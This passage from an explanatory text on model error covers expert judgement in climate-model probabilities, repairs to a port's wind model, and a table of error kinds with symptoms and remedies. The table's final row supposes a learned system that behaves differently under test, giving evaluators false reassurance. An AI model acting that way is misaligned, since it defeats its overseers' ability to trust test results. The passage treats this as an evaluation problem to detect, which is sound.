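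Thompson and Smith's example is the IPCC's decision to call the models' 90 per cent range for global temperature in 2100 only "likely". They note that taking a model's probabilities at face value is also an expert judgement, namely that its structure is perfect. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed hawkmoth argument, which they also use. The experts may be badly calibrated, though, and nobody can check their forecast for 2100 in time. Thompson and Smith usefully suggest asking a modelling team whether, with a hundred times the resources, it would refine the current model's probabilities or build a better model. A team that would build a better model probably shouldn't present its current probabilities as complete.

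The port can combine these repairs. It could withdraw the table in gales now, collect readings during storms, and add a wind term when it has enough readings. The analyst has to rerun the tests after each change, because the repaired model may have a new fault.

### Symptoms and remedies

The table covers errors in a model of the world and errors in an evaluator's model of a learned system. Several of these errors can occur together, and the symptoms are clues that need checking.

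| Kind of error | Typical symptom | Effect of more data of the same kind | Observation or change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few observations | Fits to different samples disagree | Reduces the error | A longer record |
| Random noise | Scatter without a pattern | Averages it out | More readings or a more precise instrument |
| Biased instrument | Disagreement with an independent instrument | Gives a more precise wrong value | Calibration against a trusted reference |
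| Missing coverage | Good scores, then failures under new conditions | Almost none | Observations from the missing conditions |
| Missing variable | Errors that follow the variable once somebody records it | Settles on a compromise | Record the variable over a wide range and add it to the model |
| Wrong equation | Curved residuals, or parameters that change between conditions | Makes the error easier to detect but doesn't remove it | A different form, tested outside the old range |
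| Parameter that compensates for an omission | Good predictions, but a value that conflicts with direct measurement | Increases confidence in the wrong value | A separate measurement of the parameter |
| Two explanations that fit equally well | None in the available data | None | An experiment for which they predict different results |
| Test inputs unlike those in use | Failure rates in testing and use differ | Gives a more precise rate for the wrong mixture | Test inputs sampled from real use |
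| System that behaves differently under test | Possibly none in the test results | Gives false reassurance | Monitoring in use, or evidence about how the system produces its behaviour |
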